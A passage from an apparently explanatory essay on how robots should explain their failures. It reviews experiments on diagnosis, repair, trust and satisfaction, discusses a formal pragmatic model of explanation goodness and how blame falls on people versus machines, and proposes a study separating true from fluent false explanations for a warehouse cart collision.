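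An engineer who may change the design needs the causes that the bystander can't fix, and a comparison that shows which faults the fleet shares:

> The camera and the lidar both missed a black box in aisle 3. The brakes worked, so the cart would have stopped if either sensor had detected the box. The cart ahead stopped because its lens was clean, but its lidar missed the box too. Cleaning this lens will prevent a repeat, but every cart will still depend on its camera alone to detect black objects.

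An investigator who must judge the people involved needs duties as well as causes:

> The cleaner had a duty to clean the lens before the shift and did not. A clean lens would have prevented the collision. The mechanic skipped a brake inspection, but this made no difference because the brakes worked. The dispatcher followed the rules. The collision also would not have happened if the lidar could detect black surfaces, but it remains open whether anyone had a duty to correct that limitation.

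All three explanations should come from the same tested model, so that shortening one never introduces a different cause. The bystander's version would be too short for someone who supervises the cart all day. That person also needs to know not to rely on the cart near black objects when the lens is dirty.

### Five things an experiment can measure

Whether an explanation helps depends on what the listener needs to do with it. Experiments have measured helpfulness in several ways, each of which can miss a different problem.

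| Measure | What the researcher records | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Successful repair | Whether the task succeeds after the person steps in | The person followed an instruction without understanding the fault |
| Correct prediction | Whether the person can tell what the robot will do in a new case | The person believes in a false cause that usually accompanies the true one |
| Understanding of the cause | Whether the person picks the true cause from a list | The person doesn't know what to do about it |
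| Trust | How reliable or competent the person thinks the robot is | The robot will fail again |
| Satisfaction | How clear, complete and useful the explanation seems | The explanation is false |

### Finding the cause and finding the fix

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, measured understanding of the cause separately from knowledge of the repair. Participants watched a simulated robot fail to carry an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter. There were six possible causes, such as an object that was hidden from view or too far away, and each had one remedy. Everyone first diagnosed six failures without help. They then diagnosed twelve more, with one of five kinds of explanation:

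- none
- the action that failed ("could not find the object")
- the failed action and the reason (the object was hidden from view)
- the failed action and the last action that succeeded (the robot had finished scanning)
- all of these together

The analysis covered 70 people, with 13 to 15 in each group. Explanations that included the reason helped people identify the cause better than explanations that left it out or no explanation at all. They were also clearly better than no explanation at helping people choose the remedy, but Das and colleagues report no significant advantage over naming the failed action.

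The full explanation was most useful when the fault was inside the robot, where nobody could see it. In those cases, it helped people both diagnose the fault and choose a better remedy. When the fault was visible in the scene, the explanation helped people name the cause but did not significantly improve their choice of remedy.

In a second study, with 41 people, a small neural network generated explanations for failures in an office it had not trained on. These helped participants identify the cause about as much as explanations written by the researchers did. For identifying remedies, the researchers' explanations were significantly better than none, but the improvement from the network's explanations was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Das and colleagues conclude that the two kinds are equally effective, but groups of 12 to 15 are too small to establish that. The researchers also trained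 ten versions of the network and chose the one that did best on the same office failures that participants later saw, which probably inflated its results.

### Helping a real robot

Participants in that experiment only chose remedies on a screen. Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 55 people work beside a real robot that put household objects on a shelf. Over four rounds the robot handled sixteen objects and failed with nine of them. Each time it shook its head and asked for help, usually with a spoken explanation at one of three levels:

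- **Low:** the failed action and a brief request, such as "Place it for me".
- **Medium:** the failed action, its cause and a request.
- **High:** the last successful action, the failed action, its cause and a more specific request.

When the robot could not pick something up, everyone who heard a low-level or high-level explanation solved the problem in the first round, since anyone could see what was wrong. The explanation mattered much more when the robot could not reach the lower shelf. Some people wrongly put the object on the upper shelf. In the first round, 61% of those who heard the high-level explanation put it in the right place, compared with 18% of those who heard the low-level one.

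The gap persisted among people who heard the same level every time. In each of the last two rounds, 8 of 11 people succeeded with the high-level explanation and 2 of 11 with the low-level one. The medium level produced 4 successes in one of these rounds and 5 in the other, even though it included the cause. The high-level request also mentioned the location that was out of reach, so part of its advantage may come from the better instruction.

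Satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly between levels in the first round, even though success at placing objects differed more than threefold. A company that relied on these ratings would have had little reason to prefer the explanation that worked.

Longer explanations did not always help more. When an object was too heavy to carry, 82% of people succeeded in the first round with the low-level explanation, 55% with the medium and 97% with the high. Khanna and colleagues suggest that extra information can hinder people unless it points to a solution. However, the drop from low to medium was only from 9 to 6 people out of 11, so it could easily be chance.

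Two other groups heard the high-level explanation first and shorter ones later. In the third round, both groups heard the low-level explanation, and 5 of 11 and 7 of 11 people placed the object correctly, compared with 2 of 11 in a group that had never heard a fuller one. The difference was not significant. In the last round, one of the two groups heard no explanation, and its successes fell to 2. These figures come from the paper's text because its table appears to swap the last two rounds. A robot can probably shorten its explanations as people learn, but it should return to the full version when they start making mistakes.

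### Before or after the failure

A robot that notices an empty screw bin can report the problem before it tries to pick up a screw. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, compared such warnings with explanations given after the failure. Each of 186 people watched three videos of a robot that failed to put a screw in a tray. In one video, the robot reported only that it could not complete its task. In another, it said afterwards which step had failed, for example that it could not pick up a screw because it could not detect one. In the third, it gave the underlying reason in advance.

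| | No reason | Failed step, afterwards | Underlying reason, in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cause: the screw bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Correct cause: someone moved the bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Correct cause: the caddy was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |
| Confidence in the answer, 1 to 7 | 5.21 | 5.72 | 6.00 |
| Trust in the robot, 1 to 7 | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |

The advance explanations did best in every row, but we can't tell from the experiment whether timing was the reason. The robot gave the underlying cause only when it spoke early, and the same explanation given after the failure might have worked just as well. Timing itself matters when a warning would let someone refill the bin before the robot fails.

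The middle column shows that a true but incomplete explanation can mislead people. When the bin was empty, 52% of the people who heard about the failed step concluded that the bin contained screws the robot could not detect. Among people who heard no reason, only 5% chose that answer, and the most common response was "Not sure". Correct answers also rose from 24% to 38%, so the explanation helped some people but misled many others. Someone who was misled this way would adjust the camera and leave the bin empty.

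Across the three failures, people were more confident and trusted the robot more when they heard which step had failed than when they heard no reason, but their diagnoses of the moved bin were no better. If the experiment had measured only trust, the explanation would have looked successful.

### Predicting the robot

People who share a building with a robot need to know what it will do, even if they never repair it. In *What Would I Do If...?*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà tested whether passers-by in a university entrance hall could predict a robot's behaviour. For 32 hours over four days, the robot chose people to greet according to how close they were, whether they were looking at it, and how confidently it had detected them. Those who came over to its screen saw a picture of its latest choice and had to predict what it would do if another person, "Bob", were also there.

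The analysis covered 92 people in three groups. The first group saw only the robot's decision, for example that it had tried to talk to Person A. The second also saw a reason, for example that Person A was looking at the robot. The third saw the reason and a counterfactual, for example that the robot would otherwise have tried Person B. A correct prediction scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong prediction scored −1.

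The average score was 0.06 with no reason, 0.23 with a reason, and 0.03 with a reason and a counterfactual. In Love and colleagues' regressions, the reason helped significantly and adding the counterfactual removed the benefit. But this is weak evidence, because the averages differ by at most 0.20, while individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9. With around 30 people per group, each difference is smaller than its own standard error.

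If the finding holds up, the extra sentence may have been too much to take in. Love and colleagues also suggest that it could mislead people about the robot's intentions, by implying that the robot would rather have talked to Person B and had settled for Person A. Explainers would still have reason to use counterfactuals, because an investigator needs them to find the cause, even if a passer-by is better off hearing only the result.

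Also, the robot explained ordinary decisions rather than failures. Each question was about the same factor as the explanation, so someone could answer correctly without knowing anything about the robot's other rules.

### When trust rises without understanding

Even an admission with almost no content can preserve trust. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve puzzles with a robot arm that sometimes put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grip it. The robot then either carried on as if nothing had happened; apologised that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix it if necessary; or named the mistake, apologised and corrected it.

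For both mistakes, people trusted the robot more when it acknowledged a problem than when it carried on. Naming and correcting the mistake did not earn significantly more trust than the vague apology, although a vague apology would not help anyone find a faulty gripper. When the robot froze for 15 seconds instead, none of the responses made a significant difference to trust.

Experiments on other kinds of AI have produced mixed results on whether explanations raise trust. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people worked with a program for optimisation tasks. Explanations raised overall trust, whether given as a picture, rules or ordinary language, but did not consistently improve ratings of how understandable and predictable the program was. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found no significant difference in trust when a language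 model explained its plans, and concluded that the correctness of the plans mattered more.

Satisfaction is also a poor substitute for understanding. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), satisfaction with a robot's explanations correlated strongly with trust in the robot, regardless of what the explanations contained. Questions about satisfaction and trust may therefore measure the same general impression.

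*Kaspar Causally Explains* (Araujo, Holthaus and colleagues) used an earlier version of Halpern and Pearl's definition to explain why a robot could not see a picture. The robot, Kaspar, plays games that help autistic children learn to take another person's viewpoint. Twenty adults watched 16 videos and rated the explanations above neutral on every quality, including accuracy. But the study had no comparison group and no task that required using an explanation. The adults might have given similar ratings to a well-phrased false explanation.

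Kaspar has a sensible way to keep explanations short. If it is asleep and the picture is too far away, it gives only the cause that experts ranked higher, lets the child respond, and works out the causes again. This suits a game, where a failed attempt does no harm, but not the cart in Case B, where one could cause another collision.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured the danger of persuasive explanations directly, though not for robots. It defines false trust as

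false trust = (answers that people judged correct but were wrong) / (all answers that people judged correct).

False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so if people accept 50 of a model's answers and 20 of those are wrong, it is 40%. The rate was very high when explanations presented only the merits of an answer, and lowest when they presented both merits and drawbacks. A language model can write a fluent case for a wrong diagnosis as easily as for a right one, so an explanation of a failure should include the evidence against its proposed cause.

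A good test of an explanation is whether people then step in when the cart needs help and leave it alone when it doesn't. This is better than testing whether they trust the cart more, because some explanations should lower trust. For example, people who learn that the cart can miss black boxes should trust it less around those boxes.

### How much to say

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, define a good explanation as one that helps the listener make a better decision. In their model, the listener hears a message, rules out the situations in which it would be false, and chooses the action that now looks best. The speaker anticipates this and chooses a message accordingly. A more sophisticated listener also considers why the speaker chose that message. The goodness of message m is

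Goodness(m) = Σ π(a | m) R(a) − Σ π₀(a) R(a),

where both sums run over the listener's possible actions a. R(a) is the reward for action a in the situation as it really is, π(a | m) is the probability that the listener chooses a after hearing m, and π₀(a) is that probability without the message.

Their example is a house that burned down because it had a thatched roof and there had been a drought. Bob, who also has a thatched roof, knows both facts but doesn't know which of them cause fires. Mentioning either one would tell him equally much about how the fire started, but only the roof helps him decide whether to replace his own. This is a counterexample to Halpern and Pearl's condition that an explanation must cite something the listener didn't know, because Bob already knew about the thatch and learned that it helped cause the fire.

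When choosing what to say, the speaker also subtracts points for the effort of producing and understanding the message. Suppose that without the message, a bystander in Case A would call a technician, which is worth 4 points, while cleaning the lens would be worth 10. An engineer would replace the camera, which is worth 5. For the engineer, cleaning the lens would be worth 10, and both cleaning it and fitting a better lidar would be worth 30.

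| Message | Cost | Bystander: goodness | Bystander: after cost | Engineer: goodness | Engineer: after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera missed the box | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Dust on the lens hid the box from the camera | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| The same, and lidar can't detect black surfaces | 4 | 6 | 2 | 25 | 21 |

The bystander should get the middle message and the engineer the longest one. Halpern and Pearl make minimality a strict condition, but Harding and colleagues treat it only as a preference, which arises because extra detail adds a burden. An extra detail belongs in the explanation if it improves the listener's decision enough to outweigh that burden. That fits the shelf experiment, where the longest explanation produced the most successful repairs.

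If the speaker doesn't know what decision the listener faces, Harding and colleagues assume that the listener wants to be able to change the outcome in a range of likely situations. This explains why people tend to blame the red wire in Hitchcock and Knobe's experiment, where a short circuit happens only if both wires touch the battery. The black wire is usually touching already, so moving the red one usually determines whether there is a short circuit. If either wire were enough to cause one, moving the red wire would usually change nothing, and under their model, the black wire would be the better one to cite.

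The formula for goodness is incomplete because it does not require the explanation to be true. Telling the bystander that the lens had fogged up would also get it wiped, and would score the same 6 points. The false explanation would do harm later, when the bystander waited for a dusty lens to clear by itself. A designer could add future decisions to the calculation, but it is simpler to require true explanations and use the formula only to choose among them.

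### When a person and a machine both err

Readers of an investigator's report may treat a person's error and a machine's error differently. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described hypothetical crashes in which a car controlled jointly by two drivers killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than the person.

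The researchers warned that juries might therefore react too weakly to faults in automated cars. The Benavides jury held the driver more responsible than Tesla, which fits the pattern but doesn't confirm it, because the jurors heard detailed evidence about one driver and one car. Studies of hypothetical car crashes also don't show how people would divide blame between, say, an office worker and a software agent.

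A report can reduce the risk of bias by stating separately what would have happened without each error. To test whether the report's wording shifts blame unfairly, researchers could give some readers a version in which a second person makes the machine's error. If those readers blame the second person more than other readers blame the machine, the causal facts can't explain the difference, because they are the same in both versions.

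### A test that a false explanation should fail

An experiment on the cart could separate the value of a true explanation from the appeal of a fluent one. It would go as follows:

1. **Confirm the cause.** Rerun the collision with a clean lens, then with a brown box, and check that the cart stops each time.
2. **Form three groups at random.** Everyone watches the same video of the collision. One group gets no explanation. Another learns that dust covered the camera lens and that the lidar can't detect black surfaces. The last group gets a false explanation, that the cart was going too fast to stop in time.
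3. **Match the explanations.** They should have the same length, tone and timing, and nothing in the video should contradict the false one. A separate set of people should find both equally believable. The cart must not repair itself or suggest a remedy in any group.
4. **Set a task that depends on the true cause.** Participants have to make the cart stop at the box without touching the lens. They may wrap the box in brown paper, halve the cart's speed or lighten its load. Only the brown paper works, and the true explanation doesn't mention it.
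5. **Ask for predictions.** Use new cases in which the two explanations lead to different answers.
6. **Ask about the cause, then trust, then satisfaction.** These questions come last so that they can't give away the answer to the task.

For the predictions, three cases would do:

| New case | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Brown box, dusty lens, usual speed | Stops | Hits it |
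| Black suitcase, dusty lens, half speed | Hits it | Stops |
| Black box, clean lens, usual speed | Stops | Hits it |

People given the true explanation must do better on the task than both people given a false one and people given none. If they do better only than people given the false one, the false explanation may have hurt performance without the true one helping. If the two explanations raise trust equally but only the true one improves repairs, the extra trust came from hearing an explanation, whether or not it was right.

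The groups should be larger than in most of these experiments. If 30% of people would solve the task without help and 60% with the true explanation, each group needs about 42 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Afterwards, the researchers should tell all participants what really caused the collision, especially anyone who works with the carts.
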